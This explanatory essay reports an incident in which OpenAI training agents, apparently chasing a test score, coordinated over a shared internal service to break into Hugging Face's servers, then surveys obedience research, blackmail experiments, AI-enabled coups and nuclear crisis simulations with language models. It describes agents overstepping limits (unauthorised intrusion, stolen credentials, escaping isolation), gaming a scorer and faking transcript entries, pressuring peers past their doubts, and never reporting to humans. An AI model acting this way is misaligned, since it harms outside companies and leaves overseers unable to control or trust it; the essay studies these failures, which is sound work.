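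Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In a later review, OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model.

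OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could fetch software packages from a shared internal service. In May, agents in training discovered they could leave notes for each other there. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic took the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July.

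### From a request for help to an attack

By 8 July, tens of thousands of agents were running. Late that evening (all times are UTC), an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas in one part of the shared service. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed that it worked. But some agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read the transcript, the record of an agent's actions, and fail any agent that got the flag by other means. They set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

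The agent that started the board thought that a private dataset on Hugging Face might help, and asked whether anyone had login details. On 10 July another agent found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's machines. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents established on the board at the time took part, though some perhaps only briefly. In all, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

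According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after running their first command on one server.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but acknowledges that most of the agents already had the correct flag. In either case, the intent to attack a company came from the ordinary goal of passing a test, without any hostility towards Hugging Face.

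### Working in relays

The attack on Hugging Face peaked on a Saturday. The agents opened the first way in before five in the morning, ran their first command there at about four in the afternoon and were still gaining access around midnight. Any approvals they sought came from each other. By contrast, the Chinese group that used Claude in 2025 mostly took weekends off, and its AI had to wait for people to approve the next step.

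Each agent had a limited budget, so none could work indefinitely. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the agent that had started the board, and far more budget left. The first agent sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The new agent then handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. During the attack on Hugging Face, other coordinators assigned agents to different parts of the attack.

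Notes on the board also made up for lost memory. Technical resets sometimes erased an agent's recent work and its memory of it, but its messages survived. One agent found messages it could not remember sending. Human teams rely on written notes too, but a new colleague usually needs days to become useful, while agents that discovered the board during the attack joined in very quickly. The agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense to an outsider, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks.

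The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or nearly ten a minute around the clock. No human security team could have read the messages as they arrived, and the later investigation would have taken far longer without AI help.

Some of the research required agents to give up their own chances of success. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not find out how the scorer treated that answer. But it could arrange for information to reach the board after it stopped, at the risk of spoiling its own result. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Many volunteers believed they would fail anyway, because they had already seen a flag they weren't meant to have. One that still had a very large budget wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent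 that first proposed these experiments cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

This is the closest thing so far to Bostrom's copy clan, a group of near-identical programs with a common goal. It is more surprising in one way, because OpenAI had given these agents separate tasks and no common goal. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents leaving the shared work to others to focus on their own tasks. They believe the group achieved things that a single agent could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. But they found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

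### The mistake behind the attack

As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so there was probably no check to fool. The agents could have submitted the flags they had calculated on the first night and received full marks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, confirms this and concludes that the agents did not improve their scores. In its technical report, the company nonetheless states that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". That may be true of the break-in, but the break-in was only a means to a score the agents could already have got.

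The mistake was understandable, because the published version of ExploitGym does check the method and OpenAI had set up its own version differently. An agent also couldn't test the belief by submitting an answer, because it would stop running before it learned the result. Still, a thousand extra agents did not correct the error, since most were copies of one model and repeated the same conclusion to each other on the same board.

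They also made many smaller mistakes. Several set up automatic alarms to report when the scorer ran, then triggered the alarms themselves and apologised to the board. Some crashed while experimenting on their own systems. One agent volunteered to test whether it could force a reset and promised to report back, but never did. After ten minutes the others warned everyone not to repeat the test. When resets came in waves, agents made forecasts based on patterns in the timing that weren't there. Others quickly disproved one forecast, but a later one led agents to rush an experiment to beat a wave that did not come.

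Another problem was that anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, so that readers could check who had sent them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

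The agents also invented rules for shared equipment, including holds, owners and vetoes, but these worked unevenly. One agent wanted to replace a file that belonged to another agent, which had stopped responding. It looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing the file. Another agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and proceeded when none answered in time. Some agents ignored requests to pause and blocked other agents' work on Hugging Face's servers.

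None of this protected Hugging Face. The agents' error about the scorer made them waste days on their test, but it was also their main reason for attacking a company that had nothing to do with the test. People who hope that AI systems will be too error-prone to be dangerous usually imagine errors that make an attack fail, rather than errors that lead to one.

### Scruples that rarely held

The agents often recognised that they were out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues quote one that noted this and then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They found many similar remarks, but such doubts rarely changed what an agent did.

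There were exceptions. One agent recognised that another was using a Hugging Face account for malicious purposes and decided not to take part. Another gained the power to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and, as far as the investigators know, did not use it, although it kept using login details it had no right to use.

In the oddest case, an agent found working email credentials on a computer that the group had taken over. It considered writing politely to a Hugging Face user who owned a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name, the second agent was the same one that had found the exposed logins and first broken into Hugging Face's servers. Its training may have covered manipulating people more thoroughly than attacking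 computers, though neither investigation tested that.

An AI search through all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did. Some decided reporting was not their job. Others saw no way to report but didn't look for one, even though the group had internet access. One agent that found an exposed key treated the message board as the proper authority and raised the alarm there.

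A human conspiracy of this size would have been much harder to keep secret. Suppose each of 700 people had only a 1 percent chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would stay silent is

0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

or less than one in a thousand. The calculation doesn't work for copies of a single model, because they are likely to make the same choice. If the model tends not to report, adding more copies hardly raises the chance that one of them will.

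Agents also overcame each other's doubts. OpenAI describes one agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after reasoning that "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, and it found that they did not consistently distrust goals that came from one another. A crowd can sway people in the same way, but its members haven't usually been trained to cooperate with each other.

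These agents expressed some concern for others, but mostly for other agents and seldom for the people whose systems they were breaking into. In their reasoning, they mentioned fairness, altruism and the needs of their "peers", and 21 of the 100 agents in the sample joined the attack partly to help others on the board. This doesn't show whether they had anything like feelings.

### How it stopped

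At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all 11 agents that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. The agents that stopped had started at different times and hadn't been discussing the end of their budgets, so Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them. They don't know what that process was, and the timeline in OpenAI's technical report has no entry for it. It is very unlikely to have been a deliberate response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about it.

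Activity fell sharply, but the attack went on without its leaders. OpenAI records that later on 12 July the remaining agents collected more of Hugging Face's passwords and keys and downloaded a 731-megabyte private dataset. Just after midnight they took source code, and later on 13 July Hugging Face locked them out. One agent that could no longer connect concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

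Agents stayed active inside OpenAI for another six days. On 13 July they gained administrator control of the package service. On 19 July agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain that control. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 that day, a Sunday, and staff began to stop the test at 17:37. They reacted within a working day, but that was still slow compared with the agents, which in those five and a half hours read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took over one of the machines that ran the service.

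Once people at OpenAI understood what was happening, they could end it, because the models ran on the company's own computers. They blocked the test, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. On 25 July they stopped all use of the research model. The agents had stored files and run programs on outside services, but neither investigation describes an agent moving its own model there.

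The delay occurred because people did not recognise what they saw. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using the message board, and the alert of 27 June came 22 days before anyone began to shut the agents down permanently. OpenAI believes its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident, so the claim doesn't show how well the system would catch a different one.

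### How far to trust the evidence

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, supplied the data and could remove confidential details from their report. They say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model themselves. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this affected some of their wording, but they stand by their findings.

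After their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which held only around 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then gave them a far more complete set, covering a little over 90 percent of what happened on the message board. They found entries that the agents had faked in at least 96 of the transcripts. All of these were small, obvious tests, but better fakes would have been harder to spot.

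A greater weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, did most of the reading. It made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have. The sequence of events is fairly secure because messages, transcripts and Hugging Face's own records support it, but the counts of motives and doubts are rougher.

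For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. After the incident, it built a new test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

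A hundredfold reduction would have cut July's 700 attackers to seven. Seven agents might never have found each other, and the attack depended heavily on shared discoveries. But a single agent found both the exposed logins and the first way in, so a small number could still do harm. OpenAI reports the size of the reduction but not the original rate. The reduction also does little to address the risk from people who run a model without such protections, and OpenAI expects other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, to be as capable soon.

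### Warning shot or freak event

OpenAI's summary of the incident calls it a "warning shot" for the world, while its technical report calls it an outlier that needed several rare conditions at once: impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The technical report's description is less reassuring than it sounds, because impossible tasks are common outside tests and companies are deliberately building models that persist and cooperate. Strong filters and a properly isolated network would make a repeat less likely, but only if people keep both in place.

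In late July, before the details came out, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the break-in the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system planning and carrying out such an attack, and complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also called it the first of its kind. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI to publish the details and provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence. Google claimed in November to have seen the first fully automated attack, but that makes sense only if the claim is limited to attacks that a person intended.

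Some of the alarm came from OpenAI's own staff. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes a well-known OpenAI researcher, who posts as Roon, as seeming "spooked". Others wanted evidence first. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) includes the question of how the system had rationalised its behaviour. The transcripts later partly showed how. The usual justification was that the task was impossible and others were already doing the same thing.

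In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and hacker, calls OpenAI's disclosure a public relations announcement first and an apology second. He adds that if he had committed the same crime, lawyers would have written his press release. OpenAI had an interest in showing how capable its models were, but the independent investigation supports the main facts, many of which embarrass the company.

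Hutchins also points out that the law on hacking by AI is unclear, because the offence is knowingly breaking into a system. Fear of prosecution restrains many human hackers, but the agents in July had no such fear. The people who might have stopped them for fear of being prosecuted didn't know about the attack.

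## Orders to do harm: when people refuse and when machines do

No one ordered OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but most organised violence begins with an order, and the person who receives it can refuse, stall or deliberately miss. Campaigners against autonomous weapons argue that a machine would do none of these things because it feels nothing for the victim. Whether that makes a machine more dangerous than a human subordinate depends on how often people actually refuse, and on whether developers can train machines to refuse.

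### The soldier who holds fire

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a law clinic at Harvard, calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without effective human supervision. One of its examples is a child who points a gun at a soldier. The laws of war might allow the soldier to shoot, but he might think of his own children, hold fire, and try to capture the child or advance by another route. A robot could not identify with the child, so nothing would prompt it to look for a gentler solution. Because the law might not protect the child, programming a robot to obey it would not fully replace compassion.

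Soldiers also hold back because they fear punishment. Human Rights Watch argues that replacing them with robots would remove this restraint too, since a robot cannot fear a court martial and no person would clearly be to blame. The commander may not have known what the robot would do, the programmer could not have foreseen every situation, and courts seldom punish manufacturers for how armies use their weapons.

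The argument soon drew attention from campaigners and governments. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began work in April 2013, and that November 117 states agreed to hold an expert meeting on such weapons.

The argument that compassion restrains people relies more on examples than on measurement. The example of the child with the gun is hypothetical, and the strongest claim in *Losing Humanity* about human reluctance to kill comes from the scholar Armin Krishnan, who writes that most people would rather die than kill somebody. Human Rights Watch also concedes that fear and rage lead some soldiers to attack civilians.

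Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, builds his reply on that concession in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians by needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. However, the survey covers only failures of restraint, and nobody has a matching count of how often compassion kept someone from shooting.

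Arkin gives several reasons to expect robots to behave better, and the best is that a robot needn't protect itself. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot to stay alive, but a robot can wait to find out because its commander can accept losing it.

Two of Arkin's other reasons look weaker after July 2026. He hoped that machines would avoid the human habit of fitting new information to existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the US Navy shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But OpenAI's agents kept their mistaken belief about the scorer for days. He also hoped that robots serving beside soldiers would report abuses, but none of those agents told a human about the break-in. Nobody had designed the agents for the job Arkin had in mind, but their behavior shows that machines don't automatically have either quality.

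Arkin calls his research very preliminary and lists unsolved problems, such as telling fighters from civilians. Elsewhere he limits his proposal largely to narrow missions like clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter.

His reply works much better for crimes that soldiers commit in the heat of battle than for cases where the order itself is the crime. The reasons he lists for killing civilians in war include revenge and recklessness, but also ethnic cleansing, strategic advantage and punishing a population to make it comply. Commanders can plan the last three calmly, and a robot without anger could still carry them out.

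### How often people refuse

The best-known evidence on obedience comes from experiments the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the victim was acting. In the version people usually cite, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

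Obedience varied widely across Milgram's versions of the experiment. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about one volunteer in five obeyed to the end. When two actors posing as volunteers refused to go on, 4 of 40 real volunteers continued to the end. But when someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer only helped with the procedure, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Critics have questioned how many volunteers believed the shocks were real, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Still, people seem to refuse more readily when the authority is far away or others refuse first, and much less readily when their own part in the harm looks small.

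The idea that soldiers are deeply reluctant to kill has a weaker basis. It owes much to *Men Against Fire*, a 1947 book by the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall. According to *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Engen, 2011), Marshall claimed that no more than 15 to 20 percent of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle. He put this down to an inner resistance to killing that he thought normal people share. He believed it had operated in every war.

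Marshall probably had no proper data. He said he had interviewed more than 600 companies about their battles, but the historian Roger Spiller pointed out that, at the pace Marshall described, the interviews would have continued until well after the war. History News Network quotes Spiller's conclusion that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention". According to HistoryNet, Marshall's notes do not record him asking any soldier whether he had fired his weapon.

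Even accurate figures wouldn't have supported Marshall's explanation. Engen argues that Marshall could at best have learned how each man behaved in one action, so he couldn't know whether the same men held back every time. If a random fifth of a company fired in each battle, about 89 percent of the men would fire at least once in ten battles (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

Soldiers also hold fire because they see no target, are afraid or don't want to give away their position. Canadian infantry, who fought the same enemy with similar equipment, were trained to wait until a shot would be effective. Canadian officers who commented on the amount of shooting usually complained that there was too much. Some American reports described men failing to fire, so the problem may have been real in places, but there is little evidence that mercy caused it.

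Arkin also cites Marshall's 15 percent, as evidence that people make poor fighters. The same doubtful number can therefore be used to argue that soldiers are merciful or that they are ineffective. History News Network adds that Marshall reported that 55 percent of men fired in the Korean War. If Marshall was right about both wars, the share who didn't fire nearly halved within a few years, which suggests that armies can train away much of the resistance.

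Arkin and Human Rights Watch agree that distance weakens compassion. Arkin writes of "numbed killing" by drone crews in Nevada, and Human Rights Watch notes that some drone operators compare their strikes to a video game. A person in charge of a weapon may show less mercy than campaigners hope if that person sees the victims only on a screen.

### Paying people and models to cheat

Researchers can compare how people and machines respond to instructions to cheat, since they can't order them to hurt someone. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for reporting ten rolls of a die. The writers earned one cent for every point reported, so inflating the rolls earned them more. Another 975 people and OpenAI's GPT-4 then carried out the instructions. The 975 people earned 5 cents for each report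 that matched what the writer wanted, which gave them a reason to obey.

In a second experiment, the writers earned money by sorting numbers and then told an agent how much of it to declare. A tax of 35 percent on the declared income went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity.

Human and machine agents almost always followed honest instructions. When the person giving instructions wanted the most dishonest report possible, people complied only about 25 to 40 percent of the time. The four language models tested complied about 95 percent of the time in the die task and about 60 percent in the tax task. The gap remained when people received instructions meant for machines and machines received instructions meant for people, so differences in wording don't explain it.

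However, people lost little money by refusing. The ten rolls included two sixes, so someone who reported them honestly to a writer who wanted ten sixes earned 10 cents instead of 50. Each person carried out four sets of instructions and the researchers paid for one, picked at random, so a refusal cost 10 cents on average. People may refuse far less often when they could lose their job or, as in an army, their freedom.

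Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to the moral burden of cheating, which a person has to live with and a machine doesn't. They also suggest that the models complied less with the tax instructions because tax evasion is a well-known wrong. If so, the models had learned to avoid particular kinds of wrongdoing but had no general reluctance that would extend to unfamiliar kinds. This could also explain why the Hugging Face agent vetoed a manipulative email while helping to break into the company's servers.

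People's honesty also depended on how they gave instructions. When they reported their own die rolls, 95 percent were honest. That fell to about 75 percent when they wrote explicit rules for a simple program, and to about half when they chose example data to train it. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them avoid telling the machine to lie, only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. Similarly, Claude Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers in a vending simulation after Andon Labs gave it a financial goal, without needing to be told to lie.

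People who gave written instructions did not clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from other people. In the tax experiment, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0 percent of the income on average, and machines to declare 82.9 percent.

Köbis and colleagues then added a warning to the dishonest instructions. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest banned misreporting. The researchers placed each warning either in the standing instructions that a developer gives a model or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly stopped cheating whichever warning it received. The other three still mostly cheated with the die unless the ban came at the end of the user's message. In the tax experiment, any warning placed there usually worked, except on Meta's Llama 3.3.

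A ban in that position may work simply because it is the latest and clearest order, in which case the models were still just obeying. The position is also impractical for a safeguard, because a person who wants to cheat is unlikely to add the ban. A company could add it automatically, but would have to foresee each kind of wrongdoing.

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a model from late 2026 would comply. Developers have trained newer models to refuse more kinds of harmful requests, but people still got around those refusals in the cases from 2025 and 2026.

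A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. In *Agentic Misalignment*, experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models worked for fictional companies and learned that someone planned to replace them. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed the person responsible, and in a more extreme version some left him to die. Sceptics called the scenarios contrived, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately left the models few other options. That objection is weaker since the break-in at Hugging Face, which harmed a real company, although no threat of replacement prompted that attack.

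### Rulers who no longer need to persuade anyone

The difference between human and machine obedience could matter most when the order is to fire on a crowd. Human Rights Watch argues that even the most hardened troops can eventually turn on a leader who orders them to shoot their own people, and that an autocrat with autonomous weapons would not have to fear this. Amodei makes the same argument about AI in general. Human Rights Watch also expects elected leaders to go to war more readily if none of their own soldiers can die.

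*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a handful of people seize a country. This has so far required many people, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, but AI might do their work. The paper warns about AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group keeping the most capable models to itself.

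The rates from the die experiment give a rough sense of what could change. Suppose an order has to pass through ten people, each of whom obeys with a probability of 0.4, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. For ten machines that each obey with a probability of 0.95, it is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Neither figure is a forecast, because cheating at dice is very different from shooting at a crowd, soldiers watch what their comrades do, and a commander can replace a soldier who refuses. Ten copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all ten obey would be nearer to 0.95.

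Refusing an order to do harm seems to matter most when the people giving it can't find anyone else to carry it out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against demonstrators in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other units opened fire. In Moscow two years later, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. Obedient machines would let leaders replace people who refuse in almost every role that software or robots can fill.

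A coup may need fewer plotters well before anyone has an army of robots. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos let a small group disrupt important digital infrastructure at a chosen moment. It also predicts that rival companies, and eventually makers of freely available models, will catch up. The first claim is easy to believe after the hacker whose agents breached more than 100 companies in 2026. But shutting down a ministry's computers is much easier than getting its staff to take orders from a new government, and the plotters would still need cooperation for that.

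### Who can remove a refusal

If training works, a machine's refusal could be firmer than a soldier's. Soldiers' scruples differ, so an officer can look for someone more willing. If a model refuses to fire on demonstrators, every copy of it probably will too. A model also has no family to threaten, and it won't grow used to killing over a long war.

The same uniformity makes the refusal easier to remove. An army has to harden each recruit, and some may still refuse when given the order. Whoever controls a model's training can change the model once and install the new version in every machine.

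People with much less power can also get past a refusal, as the Chinese group did in 2025 by giving Claude a cover story. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model such as Llama and retrain it at home.

Buyers can avoid refusals without altering a model. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. People preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A government buying weapons could likewise run trials and buy the model that never refused.

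Developers also have to decide whom a model may disobey. A model that refuses a criminal order from a president must be able to defy its owner, but developers also want people to be able to correct it or shut it down. One compromise is to let the model decline to act but not resist correction or shutdown. A weapon built this way would refuse to fire on the crowd, then let engineers retrain it to fire. The power to stop the order would move from thousands of soldiers to a few engineers, who could refuse to retrain the weapon, and to anyone able to observe the retraining.

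## Simulated nuclear crises: human and machine restraint under pressure

A soldier can show restraint by refusing an order to fire, but a leader deciding whether to order a nuclear strike has no superior to disobey. How far a nuclear crisis goes depends on the restraint of that leader and a few officers near the weapons. Because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, researchers study these decisions in crisis simulations.

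In a typical simulation, each player leads a country in a dispute. Every turn, the players choose from a list of actions that may run from concessions through sanctions and conventional attacks to nuclear war. Strategists call this list an escalation ladder, after a 44-rung version that Herman Kahn published in 1965. The organisers work out the consequences, tell the players what the others did, and start the next turn. Armed forces have long run such games with people, and more recently researchers have had language models play them.

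News reports on these experiments often fail to distinguish whether the models understand their opponents from whether they are reluctant to use nuclear weapons. A player could understand its opponent well and still have no reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

### The first games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of eight fictional countries. In each game, copies of one model led all eight countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a neutral situation, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even in the neutral situation. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

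No people played that game, so it can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move crisis between the United States and China. People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they had to write out a discussion among the players or just name the team's actions. The game had no nuclear options, so it provides no direct evidence about reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

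### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the experiment that drew the most attention. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

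The ladder had 30 rungs. Eight were concessions, one was a return to the starting positions, 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten were nuclear. Payne gave each rung a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only written descriptions.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. It then announced an intended action and chose its real one, which could be different. Both sides acted at the same time and saw each other's announcements only afterwards. Territory usually shifted towards the side that escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, while 12 had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns.

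### Reading the opponent

Claude's predictions came within 50 points of the opponent's move 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2 and 51 percent for Gemini. These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because all the non-nuclear forms of pressure have values between 3 and 100. A prediction of a small border raid, at 50, counted as accurate if the opponent did anything from standing still to all-out conventional war.

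Models made large errors less often, but sometimes lost the game because of them. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning and mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would set off a demonstration explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities with nuclear attack and won. Gemini twice made a similar mistake against GPT-5.2, even though in one of those games it had noted that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide a real strike.

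Payne also credits the models with skilful deception. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, while its mid-level actions went beyond them 70 percent of the time. Payne concludes that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. That may be right, but grouping the results by the level of the action would produce some of this pattern anyway. Even if actions and announcements differed at random, an action high on the ladder would be more likely to exceed its announcement than one near the bottom.

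The best-known example of deception is even weaker, because GPT-5.2 did what it had said it would do. After showing restraint for 18 turns of one game, it announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes for the next turn and chose exactly that. A random accident built into the game then turned its choice into all-out war. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 using its reputation for restraint to surprise Gemini with a nuclear attack.

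The models could clearly reason about what an opponent believed and wanted. They did worse when an opponent changed its behaviour, which is also a common failing in people. No people played, so it is unknown whether they would have predicted better than the models.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. Headlines about bloodthirsty machines followed. One critic answered them in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a LessWrong post, pointing out that no model chose tactical nuclear use or anything above it in more than 11 percent of its actions. Both figures can be true, because a game contained about 31 actions on average. If each action had a 10 percent chance of reaching that level, independently of the others, the chance of at least one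 in a game would be

1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.96

The 95 percent may also include some games that involved only threats. Payne counted every action at or above a limited nuclear strike as use, but two of the actions above that level are threats. By his account, players made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If so, at least 17 of the 21 games still involved actual use.

All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two, accidents escalated GPT-5.2's chosen action to all-out war. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he contradicts this in his main text. The LessWrong post objects that the accidents, which happened 46 times, could only make an action more aggressive.

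No model made even a symbolic concession in any game, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming". However, his rules gave players little reason to concede, since the side that escalated less usually lost ground. In 1962, by contrast, Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret agreement to remove missiles from Turkey. He also avoided a war that might have killed millions, whereas Payne's scoring didn't count deaths.

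The instructions also encouraged aggression. One scenario told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under identical instructions, so the wording can't have determined the results. But the wording could still have made all the models more aggressive.

GPT-5.2's behaviour varied the most. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models and reached the level of nuclear use in only one of six games, counting each side of its game against itself separately. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Payne suspects that training to avoid harmful answers made it reluctant to escalate but didn't rule escalation out. The deadline scenarios also described more desperate situations, so the deadline may not have been the only cause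 of the change.

### Different tests, different answers

Two later studies tested GPT-5.2 in different settings rather than repeating Payne's games. Together they show how much the results depend on the question being tested.

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had experts write 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The escalation questions offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Eight models answered every version of every question five times. All of them, including GPT-5.2, recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of their answers about escalation. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

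In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of an invented board game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs in every condition, even when its side was sure to win without a strike.

So GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in one test and almost always chose it in another, probably in large part because the tests rewarded different things. Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation and set no winning condition, while Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win. GPT-5.2 may be truly reluctant to use nuclear weapons but still use them when a task makes winning the only goal.

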